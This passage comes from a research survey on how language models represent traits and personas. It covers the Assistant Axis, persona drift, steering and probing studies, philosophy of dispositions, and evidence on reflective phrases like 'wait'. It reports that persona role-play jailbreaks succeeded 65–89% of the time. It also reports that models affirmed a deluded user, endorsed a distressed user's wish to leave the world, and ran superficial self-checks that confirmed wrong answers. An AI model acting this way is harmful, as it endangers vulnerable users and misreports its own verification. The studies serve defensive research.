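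The team applied principal component analysis to these vectors. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 of these directions, called components, explained 70% of the variance among the roles. The first component was much the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between models in the roles' positions on it. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other.

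The team then projected the default Assistant's activations onto the components. On the first component, the Assistant lay 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On each of the next nine, it was at least 27% of the way in from either extreme. This suggests that a model's characters differ most in how much they resemble the Assistant. Part of the result may come from the partial role-play vectors, since they mix a role with the Assistant by definition.

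For their experiments the team used a simpler direction, which they call the Assistant Axis:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \text{ as the default Assistant}) - \text{mean}(\text{full role-play vectors}).$$

At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model. Steering away from the Assistant made the models take their roles more literally. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. After steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. In base models, steering towards the Assistant made the text sound more like a therapist or consultant describing their work, so the axis seems to predate the Assistant.

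#### Drift

Lu and colleagues also measured how conversations move a model along the axis. For each of four subjects, another model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

Where the model drifted depended more on the user's last message than on momentum from earlier turns. The content of that message alone explained 53–77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away.

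Earlier turns still have some influence. In a small experiment in *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) took a conversation in which Qwen had begun describing itself as conscious. They shifted the stored activations from its earlier replies along the Assistant Axis without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, Qwen always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original activations and a language model with the edited ones. The character therefore persists partly because the network reuses activations from earlier turns.

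Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used a sparse autoencoder to find a related effect in the much smaller Gemma-3-4B. Strengthening one feature made the model write as an immersed character, and suppressing it made the model write as a detached assistant again. The feature was active in 4.3% of ordinary replies, but in 23% of replies to users who expressed stress.

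#### What limiting the drift did

To see whether drift causes harm, Lu and colleagues put a floor under the projection, a method they call activation capping:

$$h' = h - \hat v \cdot \min(h \cdot \hat v - \tau,\ 0).$$

If the floor τ is 3.0, the formula adds 1.8 times the unit vector $\hat v$ to an activation whose projection is 1.2, and leaves one whose projection is 4.0 unchanged. The team set τ at the 25th percentile of the recorded projections, which is about the Assistant's average projection, and applied the floor at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

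Their main test used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play someone who would comply with a harmful request. These succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three original models, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same requests without a persona. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% according to the paper, or roughly half according to Anthropic's summary of it, without reducing overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

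In one simulated conversation, a user who believed they were awakening an AI mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it responded cautiously and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

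Position on the axis evidently contributes to these behaviours, but it is a poor guide to which character the model is playing. In tests that set a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second, distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with compliance (absolute correlations of 0.39–0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model complied more often as the demon. The axis also combines calmness, an AI identity and trained caution, and capping can't show which of these prevents the harm. None of the three models tested was a frontier or reasoning model.

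### Does a trait keep its vector when the character changes?

The Assistant Axis concerns which character is present. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines whether a model represents a trait the same way in each character. It extracted trait vectors again after prompting a model to adopt various personas, and found that the same trait had a materially different vector under a different persona. The differences followed a consistent pattern across traits and personas. Where two vectors for a trait were dissimilar, steering with them changed behaviour differently, and probes differed in how well they worked. A probe built on the default Assistant may therefore work less well when the model is playing another character.

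The persona's position in activation space can't explain these differences, because it cancels in the subtraction. They could come from word choice, though. An assertive pirate and an assertive librarian use different words, and a vector averaged over their answers will reflect those words as well as the assertiveness. Measuring the trait before the answer begins, or on identical text, would help separate the effect of wording from the trait.

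Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did use matched text. They looked for evaluative representations, which encode how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Ice cream, for example, can be represented as good, which is evaluative, or as cold, which is descriptive. They asked Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and used the choices to calculate a utility score for each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the score from activations at the end of the task prompt. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

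The team then wrote responses to 500 harmful requests and to 500 benign ones on the same topics. They measured the probe's score on each response, first with Gemma as the Assistant and then with a prompt that made it evil. For comparison, they trained a second probe on a text encoder, a separate network that represents what a passage is about. The table shows the average score for harmful responses minus the average for benign ones.

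| Probe trained on | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Only the probe on Gemma's own activations changed sign, so the content of the text doesn't explain the reversal. The direction apparently represents what is good by the current character's standards.

The Assistant's probe transferred to other personas, but only weakly in the hardest case. The evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's and +0.24 with the probe's predictions. The probe therefore did better than guessing from the Assistant's preferences, but it explained only about 6% of the variance. Steering had a much larger effect. Under six personas, adding the vector to one task and subtracting it from the other moved the share of choices for the first from about 5% to about 95%. In open-ended answers, steering with the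 same vector made the evil persona more evil but did not make the Assistant more evil.

So one direction can serve the same function in every character and still lead to opposite behaviour. Someone who had studied only the Assistant might have labelled this direction "prefers harmless tasks", which would have been wrong for the evil persona.

In an earlier abstract, published by the research training programme MATS, Gilg and colleagues called the representation "largely shared across personas". In the later version, they claim only that some preference information transfers. Steering didn't work in Qwen, and the probes transferred almost nothing in either direction between Qwen's default Assistant and a sadist created by fine-tuning. This may be because a larger model has room to represent its characters' preferences separately, or because fine-tuning changes a model more deeply than a prompt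 does.

Beckmann and Butlin favour a distinction of the second kind. They separate personas, the stable profiles a model returns to, from roles, which are superficial and sit on top of a persona. The Assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model with Voldemort as its persona does not. The experiments in *When role playing do models believe what they say* support this distinction. A model playing a historical figure stopped defending the luminiferous aether when a user challenged it, but emergently misaligned models stood by their misaligned claims about half the time under the same pressure. A persona prompt may therefore leave most of the Assistant's dispositions unchanged. If so, tests that use only prompts will make traits look more universal than they are.

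### Dispositions that several characters share

An experiment by Marks and colleagues themselves gives some support to the view that some dispositions belong to the network. They wrote a user's message in which a coin toss decides whether Claude will solve a problem about dice or write a program for poisoning a city's water, and they stopped the text just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the side that assigned it the dice problem 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave each side about even odds. The Assistant's preferences therefore affect the text even when the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues suggest that its traits may leak into everything the network writes. But a trait that leaks into every character's lines would differ little from a trait of the network.

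Danilov and colleagues looked for such overlap directly. They gave Gemma-3-4B emotional messages to answer as itself and as four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy). A feature that made the model validate and comfort the user was active in at least 99.5% of samples, both for the model as itself and for each persona. When the model wrote stories, features for the Assistant's traits appeared in no more than 2.2% of samples. They conclude that role-play personas are built on top of the Assistant, while characters in stories are not. The contrast with stories is weaker than it looks, because a story has no distressed user to comfort. The overlap among the personas is more informative, although none of the four had any reason to be unkind.

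A trait vector that predicted and caused the same behaviour under every persona would be much stronger evidence that the disposition belongs to the network. For example, researchers could extract a vector for checking arithmetic while the model plays the Assistant. When the model plays a careless pirate, the projection onto that vector should predict which sums the pirate rechecks, and adding the vector should make him recheck more of them. The same should hold for a careless character that developers have trained into the weights. The researchers would also need a baseline like that of Gilg and colleagues, because the vector might predict the pirate's behaviour only to the extent that he behaves like the Assistant.

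Supporters of the persona selection model could accept even this result, since they expect characters to share a set of traits and differ in how much of each they have. The vector would show that the network itself is disposed to check only if it also became active about as often whichever character was speaking, including characters with no reason to be careful. The comforting feature in Gemma partly meets that standard for four mild personas in a small model. The preference probe failed when Gilg and colleagues tried it on the fine-tuned sadist.

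## The view that a disposition has no single internal counterpart

On a third view, a trait often has no single internal state behind it, so a model may reliably flatter its users although no one state produces the flattery. Supporters of trait vectors and of the persona selection model, by contrast, both expect to find a compact state behind a trait, though they disagree about whether the trait belongs to the network or to a character. One argument for the third view comes from philosophers writing about people, and another comes from experiments that measured many traits and found that the internal directions don't match the trait words.

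### Dispositions as patterns of behaviour

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that words such as "vain" and "clever" name hidden events in the mind. He argued that to call glass brittle is to say what would happen if something struck it, not to report its present state. Ryle called such statements inference tickets because they entitle a person to infer one fact (the glass broke) from another (someone hit it).

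Most of the dispositions that interested Ryle show up in more than one way. In his example, Jane Austen could convey the particular pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* only by showing what she did, said and felt in a great many situations. *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012), an essay on Ryle's book, notes that he called intelligence "indefinitely heterogeneous" and didn't think any series of if-then statements could capture it. Self-correction also takes many forms. A model can redo a sum, rerun a program, withdraw a claim about history or abandon a plan. People group these under one name because they serve the same purpose, but that isn't a reason to expect a single mechanism behind them.

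Dennett's account in *Real Patterns* (1991) allows a disposition to be real without a single internal counterpart. It counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full listing. For example, "alternate black and white" can replace a list of a thousand dots, and it remains useful if a few dots are the wrong colour. Beliefs are real in this sense, much as centres of gravity are. Both help people predict what an object will do, but nobody would find either by taking the object apart. By the same standard, a model really is a flatterer if describing it as one predicts many of its answers and is shorter than listing them.

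Schwitzgebel (2013), in *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes*, applies the idea to attitudes in general. To have an attitude is mainly to match a stereotype, a set of dispositions that ordinary people regard as characteristic of it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will look there when they want one, conclude that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised to find none. Because the stereotype includes dispositions to have experiences, such as surprise, as well as dispositions to act, the account isn't behaviourist. Schwitzgebel's earlier *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) already included both kinds.

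Schwitzgebel thinks that when a person matches the stereotype for a belief in some respects but not others, there is often no hidden fact about whether they "really" have the belief. The models that Kocielnik and colleagues steered showed this kind of partial match, answering questionnaires like risk-takers but playing the games much as before. A dispositionalist can describe what the models did in each setting without asking which setting revealed their true attitude to risk.

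### The realist reply

Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, explains that Schwitzgebel calls his own account superficial, in contrast to deep accounts, which identify a belief with whatever causes the pattern on the surface. A deep account is attractive because it explains the pattern. If vanity is just a pattern of boasting, it can't cause the boasts. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, accordingly propose a theory on which beliefs involve mental representations whose causal role psychologists can study. Realists about dispositions likewise insist on a causal basis, such as the microstructure that makes a glass fragile.

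In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett imagines a man who learns that his bank account is overdrawn and concludes that the bank is holding "anti-cash" in a container with his name on it. The man is wrong about the container, but the bank does hold a record of his account, and that record causes the cash machine to refuse him. So the realist is right that there must be a cause.

The cause could still be more than one thing. The bank could keep several records and consult different ones for different transactions. Lewis allowed that different fragile things may have different causal bases, and one model could likewise have several bases for one disposition. Self-correction may be an example, since the backtracking direction researchers have found is only one of several triggers (see "What triggers self-correction inside a model").

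Philosophy therefore doesn't settle whether a disposition's basis in a language model is compact or spread over billions of weights, and researchers have to find out by examining models.

### Five traits and one agency axis

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, looked for five traits in the open-weight model Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B while it worked as an agent. The traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, deference and risk calibration (here, a willingness to try new approaches and tolerate uncertainty).

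Yap generated 1,520 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair meant to bring out a trait and the other to suppress it. For each trait, he trained a linear probe on sparse-autoencoder features to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, then converted the probe's weights into a direction in the residual stream. He used these directions to steer the model as it attempted 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were requests for help, and it made no tool calls in 38% of runs.

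The table gives the results at the best setting Yap found for each vector. The probe's fit, R², is the share of variation in the labels that the probe explains on new prompts. The effect is in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Vector | Fit of the probe (R²) | Effect on tool calls other than asking for help (*d*) | Runs with no tool calls |
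|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.865 | 1.04 | 36% |
| Tool use | 0.792 | 0.39 | 26% |
| Deference | 0.737 | 0.80 | 46% |
| Persistence | 0.561 | 0.28 | 40% |
| Risk calibration | 0.795 | 0.00 | 70% |

Yap also measured how each vector affected all five behaviours, and no vector had its largest effect on its own trait. All five made Qwen less likely to ask for help, even the deference vector, perhaps because Yap's definition of deference includes taking instructions literally, and a model that does so may have fewer questions. He concludes that the five traits are mostly variations on a single agency axis, which runs from deferring to the user to acting alone. The vectors did lead Qwen to use different tools, however. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches.

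Two of the five vectors, persistence and risk, are weak evidence for this axis. They had the largest apparent effects on autonomy (*d* = 1.29), but Yap counted a run as autonomous if Qwen never asked for help, even if it used no tools at all. Neither vector significantly increased the other tool calls, so they seem to have stopped Qwen from asking for help without making it act more. The other three vectors are better evidence because they all made it act more.

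Even for those three, the axis describes Qwen's behaviour rather than a direction inside the model. The five vectors were nearly perpendicular, with no pair having a cosine similarity above 0.086. Most of them came from different layers, which makes the comparison hard to interpret, but nothing suggests that Yap had found the same direction several times. Several trait words thus correspond to one broad tendency, which several directions can produce.

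Risk calibration is the trait that Yap could probe but not steer. Its probe fitted as well as the tool-use probe, which came from the same layer and the same autoencoder, yet its vector didn't make Qwen bolder. Yap calls the direction causally inert. That is too strong, because adding it left Qwen making no tool calls in most runs. The direction had an effect, just not the one its label suggests. The probe had also learned only to distinguish prompts that invite risk from prompts that discourage it, which is easier than predicting what a model will do. (The general gap between reading a property and controlling behaviour is the subject of "Whether a model uses what a probe can read".)

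The autonomy vector worked when Yap added it only while Qwen was processing the prompt, but had no detectable effect when he added it only while Qwen was generating its response. Whether Qwen asks or acts apparently depends on what it computes before it generates anything.

### Can steering single out a direction?

There is a mathematical reason to expect more than one vector to work. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that adding a small vector *v* to an activation changes the model's output scores by approximately *Jv*. Here *J* is a matrix that records how much each output score responds to each number in the activation. If *J* turns some other vector $v_0$ into zero, then

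$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv,$$

so *v* and *v* + $v_0$ steer the model equally well. Suppose that an activation has two numbers and that the later layers ignore the second. Then (3, 4) and (3, −4) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is −0.28.

The proof is sound, but it is weaker evidence against a single counterpart than it first appears. Both vectors in the example share the component that has an effect, (3, 0), and differ only in a component that has none. They are two imprecise estimates of one direction. In a real model *J* changes with the prompt, so a component that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another, and researchers could use this variation to narrow the estimate.

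Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea on two small models, using five traits such as politeness and formality. They added random perpendicular vectors to each steering vector, and automatic classifiers gave the resulting text nearly the same scores with or without them (the average *d* was 0.12 in one model and 0.13 in the other). But the random vectors had a length of 1, while the steering vectors kept whatever length the subtraction had given them. When the lengths matched, adding the random vector did change the next-token scores, by 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector had. The experiment shows that a trait score is too coarse to identify a direction, which is a good reason not to treat successful steering as proof that one has found *the* direction for politeness.

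### Fifty-three traits and their combinations

Zeng and colleagues applied persona vectors to a much longer list of traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if a judge model scored it at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. A steerable trait started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. An intractable trait either started low and barely changed with steering, or yielded no usable vector.

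| Kind of trait | Number | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Primary-school teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The results for the two models are very similar except on general style and personality, where Qwen has more than twice as many steerable traits. A trait such as "neuroticism" evidently doesn't always have the same kind of steerable internal representation in every model. Zeng and colleagues also report that the natural traits tend to be those that developers train for. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged which of the therapist's traits were desirable, and these judgements matched the models' defaults on 16 of 17 traits.

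A trait in the "natural" category might still have a direction that the test couldn't detect, because a trait that already scores 95 can't gain more than 5 points. Subtracting the vector would be more informative, but Zeng and colleagues didn't do this systematically. They also scored what the models wrote about a task. They classed both models as naturally autonomous, whereas Yap's larger Qwen model, given actual tools, mostly asked for help.

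The team then steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. If each trait had its own independent counterpart, adding both vectors should usually produce both traits. It did so in 64 pairs, where both traits stayed strong and neither lost more than 20 points compared with steering it alone. In 67 pairs one trait dominated, and in the remaining 40 both lost more than 20 points. All 40 were among the 120 pairs in which both traits were steerable, and none included a natural trait.

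This is suggestive, but some interference would occur even if every trait had a separate direction, because an answer can't be both thoroughly sombre and thoroughly optimistic. Two vectors at full strength also disturb the model more than one does, and the team didn't run a comparison with a random second vector. They make claims only about behaviour, not about how the model implements the traits.

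### Shared dimensions and uneven control

Overlap between trait directions is another possible source of interference. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025, presented at EACL 2026), Bhandari, Fay and colleagues computed directions for the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In each of four models, three principal components accounted for 93–96% of the variance across the five directions, and the researchers concluded that personality occupies a shared, low-dimensional space.

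Those percentages are weaker evidence of overlap than they seem. Five vectors differ from their average in at most four dimensions, so three components would account for 75% of the variance even if the five directions were equally long and unrelated. The first component is better evidence because it accounted for 50–56%, whereas such directions would give 25%. The Big Five directions therefore share something, though the overlap might come partly from the examples used to extract them, since a reply written to sound extraverted will often sound agreeable as well.

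Behaviours also differ in how well a direction can control them. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering did about as well as prompting on personality traits (90.8 out of 100 for steering, 87.9 for prompting) and on misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It did far worse on public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1) and on stock characters such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change how a model tends to respond but can't supply the facts needed to play a physicist.

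If Bas and Novak are right, this result counts against the view that dispositions have no compact counterpart, because the behaviours that a single vector controlled best were the ones that most deserve to be called dispositions. But the paper's evidence is inconsistent, since stock characters and matters of style reached higher peak scores than personality traits in a separate test of steering strengths. Steering also cut the average coherence of the answers from about 88 to 49, so some of the high trait scores may come from caricatures of the traits. Bas and Novak steered at only one layer, and steering might work at another layer for the behaviours where it failed. They also could not predict from the vectors how well steering would work, because the separation between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with success (*r* = −0.045).

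### A few attention heads

These experiments count against a neat match between trait words and directions. A compact counterpart could still exist in the parts of the network that produce the directions. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked for one among attention heads, the units in each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one and add it to the residual stream.

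The researchers studied six traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a chronic helplessness they called "loser". The persona vector for each trait changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply at one layer and then kept much the same direction to the end. Within that layer, they scored each attention head by how far its contribution pointed along the layer's overall persona vector. In each model, the same three heads scored highly for all six traits.

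Steering only those heads worked better than steering the whole residual stream. The team compared the average trait scores each method could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads reached 60.7, while steering the residual stream reached 17.8. Across tests that induced or suppressed each trait, steering the heads gave the best score in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama.

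For the ablation, the researchers told Qwen to show a trait and then set the output of the high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then in two earlier layers. The trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and general knowledge stayed about the same. Zeroing random heads did not have this effect.

The three heads are a compact mechanism, but they aren't the counterpart of any one trait. Since the same heads are involved in both evil and humour, the difference between an evil answer and a funny one must lie in what they add to the residual stream, which is again a matter of directions. Disabling the heads suppresses both traits, although the heads aren't the source of either.

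The ablation also concerned traits that a system prompt had asked for. Attention heads carry information from a prompt to later tokens, so removing these heads may just have stopped the instruction from reaching those tokens. (The heads don't carry instructions in general, because removing those in layer 20 left Qwen's score on an instruction-following test intact.) A model that flatters its users without being told to might do so through a different mechanism. Removing the heads from such a model would better test whether they matter to its own dispositions.

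In two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, Izawa and colleagues found heads of this kind in several layers instead of one. They suggest that a bigger network has room to spread the same function more widely. If so, even this shared mechanism would be less compact in the largest models.

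## The view that reflective language is a learned style

A model that writes "Wait, let me check that" may only be reproducing what its training text contains at such points. On this view, the phrase is a habit of style, like a speaker's "to be honest", and is not evidence that the model has noticed an error or is about to look for one. The view is compatible with any of the other three because it concerns only the language of reflection.

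This view holds that models copy reflective wording from their training data and that the wording serves little purpose. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but it can't settle the second, because copied wording can still serve a purpose. People, for example, learn the word "wait" from others and still say it when they notice a mistake.

### Where "wait" comes from

The rival account is based on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The model attempts many problems, and an algorithm strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that reached the right answer. Nobody gives it examples of good reasoning. During training, "wait" and similar words became several times more frequent, which led to reports of an "aha moment" in which the model learned to re-evaluate its steps. If "wait" became more frequent because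 checking helped the model reach right answers, the word would be fairly good evidence of checking.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, looked for the origin of the word "wait" in the training histories of open models. They examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models that almost never wrote it. The runs raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of them the trained model still used the word less than once per 20,000 tokens. The table compares one of these runs with other kinds of training.

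| Starting model and training | Accuracy on MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3-7B, mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3-7B base, reinforcement learning | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

Other reflective phrases didn't replace "wait". In the team's own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, "however" made up nearly all the sentence openers that matched their list of possible revision markers, and "hmm" and "hold on" almost never appeared.

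The one exception was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which went from almost no uses to 0.29 per 1,000 tokens after reinforcement learning. Many of these introduced self-corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, because its developers had increased the share of reasoning and synthetic text late in pretraining, but they can't confirm this without the data.

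By contrast, after fine-tuning on reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions that usually come from another model, 13 of 14 models whose bases lacked the word used it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The other, NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, tended to begin sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

Kou and colleagues used published copies of OLMo-3 from different points in its training to find when the word appeared. It was nearly absent throughout the main part of pretraining. It appeared during mid-training, a later stage with more selective data, when the developers added reasoning traces. The timing does not show which texts were responsible, but together with the evidence from the fine-tuned models, it makes copying by far the most likely origin.

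Reinforcement learning then more than doubled the rate in OLMo-3. The increase resembles the one in DeepSeek's run, and a researcher who saw only this stage could conclude that reflection first emerged during reinforcement learning. The increase depended on the training recipe. When the team applied its own recipe to the same base model for 400 steps, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value.

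They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,", which raised the word's rate to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. They predicted that reinforcement learning would make the word more frequent. Instead, after 400 steps the model didn't write it once in three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Nearly half of its answers had initially been too long to finish and so earned no reward, which might have favoured any change that shortened them. But the word also disappeared in a second run with a much higher length limit.

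Here the model clearly improved while losing its reflective language. A "wait" that led to useful checks might not disappear in the same way. The planted word served no purpose from the start, because the solutions were short and correct and left the model nothing to reconsider. If reinforcement learning removes useless habits, the word's increased use in OLMo-3 might mean that it was useful there, but the different result with the team's own recipe makes that hard to judge.

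### Whether the reasoning changes

A model's reflective language would matter more if its reasoning usually improved afterwards. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested this with a strict definition of an "aha" moment. They saved copies of a model at regular points in its training, called checkpoints, and had each copy attempt the same problems many times. A shift occurs when the model abandons one approach for a different one partway through an attempt. Checkpoint *k* has an "aha" moment on problem *q* if three conditions hold:

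1. The model had mostly failed until then: $P_i(\text{correct} \mid q) < \delta_1$ at every earlier checkpoint *i*.
2. It had rarely shifted until then: $P_i(\text{shift} \mid q) < \delta_2$ at every earlier checkpoint.
3. Shifting now helps: $P_k(\text{correct} \mid q, \text{shift}) - P_k(\text{correct} \mid q) > \delta_3$.

Suppose a model has failed a problem at every checkpoint so far and has never changed its approach. At the next checkpoint, it solves the problem in two of eight attempts. Two of the eight attempts contain a shift in approach, and one of those two is correct. The success rate is 50% with a shift and 25% overall, a gain of 25 percentage points, so the checkpoint qualifies if δ₃ is lower than that.

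The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on cryptic crosswords, maths problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a grid to free one of them. GPT-4o labelled the shifts only in attempts that contained a cue such as "wait" or "actually". Shifts occurred in 6.31% of more than a million attempts. Events that met all three conditions occurred in 1.79% of the smallest model's attempts.

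The second condition makes this last figure less informative than it seems. A model that had corrected itself successfully from the beginning of training would never qualify, because its earlier checkpoints would contain too many shifts. The definition measures only abilities that appear suddenly, so a low count is compatible with much ordinary self-correction. The results for all shifts are therefore more useful here.

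| Model and task | Attempts with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also give a combined figure for the smallest model, 2.57% accuracy with a shift and 16.44% without. That comparison is misleading, because about 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without them. On crosswords, attempts with a shift were actually more accurate, although the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero after the researchers adjusted for the clue and for how randomly the model picked its words.

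In maths the same adjustment reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to about 8, so more than half of the apparent harm came from the circumstances in which shifts occurred, such as harder problems. The remaining 8 points may not be harm either, because even on a single problem, a model has more reason to change its approach when an attempt is going badly. Failing attempts could therefore contain more shifts even if shifting does no harm. A fair test would compare the same partial attempt with and without the shift.

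The study is evidence against the idea that shifts reliably help these models correct their answers. Shifts didn't become more helpful later in training, and they gave no reliable benefit even in the 20% of attempts where the model was least certain of its wording. But the models were a poor choice for studying an established habit. Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models almost never produces "wait", and most of the study's attempts came from a Qwen2.5 model. Telling the smallest model to reconsider and try again did raise its maths accuracy, from 32.2% to 40.6% (see "What triggers self-correction inside a model").

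#### Checks that confirm the first answer

Models trained on long reasoning traces reflect often, and much of this reflection comes after they have reached an answer. Kou and colleagues cite *First Try Matters* (2025), by Kang and colleagues, as finding that this later reflection mostly confirms the answer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, reached a similar conclusion about DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, two open-weight reasoning models. They sorted 277,534 steps of R1's mathematical reasoning into 17 categories, some by hand and most with a language model, and examined the checks each model made after its first answer.

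R1's checks corrected five wrong answers, in each case by changing the formatting. QwQ's checks corrected none and made three right answers wrong. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning without adding anything that could have exposed a mistake.

R1 answered 96.3% of the problems correctly in one of the two main datasets and 87.0% in the other, so even an excellent checker would be expected to confirm most of its answers. The failures on wrong answers are better evidence than the high rate of confirmation, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that "let me double-check" normally introduces an independent check.

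The models could often do better when prompted. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer and cut the text off just after that answer. They gave the models instructions and examples for finding the cause of an error, considering what would have happened otherwise and changing strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers. Some of these corrections may have come from having another attempt, but the result suggests that the original checks failed for some reason other than a lack of ability.

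Unprompted reflection of this richer kind was rare, but it occurred. In one geometry problem, R1 detected that part of a triangle was supposed to have an area of 288, although the coordinates in the diagram's code gave the whole triangle an area of 81. It determined that the coordinates were only for drawing and started again. The view that reflection is purely a style doesn't fit this case. The newer MiniMax-M2 also monitored itself more effectively than R1, so the results for R1 and QwQ may not describe current models well.

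He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, had human annotators judge reflections by models from the same period, including R1 and a preview of QwQ. About 67.8% of the reflections were useless, meaning they didn't lead to the right answer. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the researchers chose answers likely to contain errors. The remaining third is also a substantial share if reflective language is supposed to have no effect on the answer.

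#### Reflection on a task without one right answer

Mathematics gives a model a fairly definite standard to check against. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) used a more open task, in which eight models had to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question on the test has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

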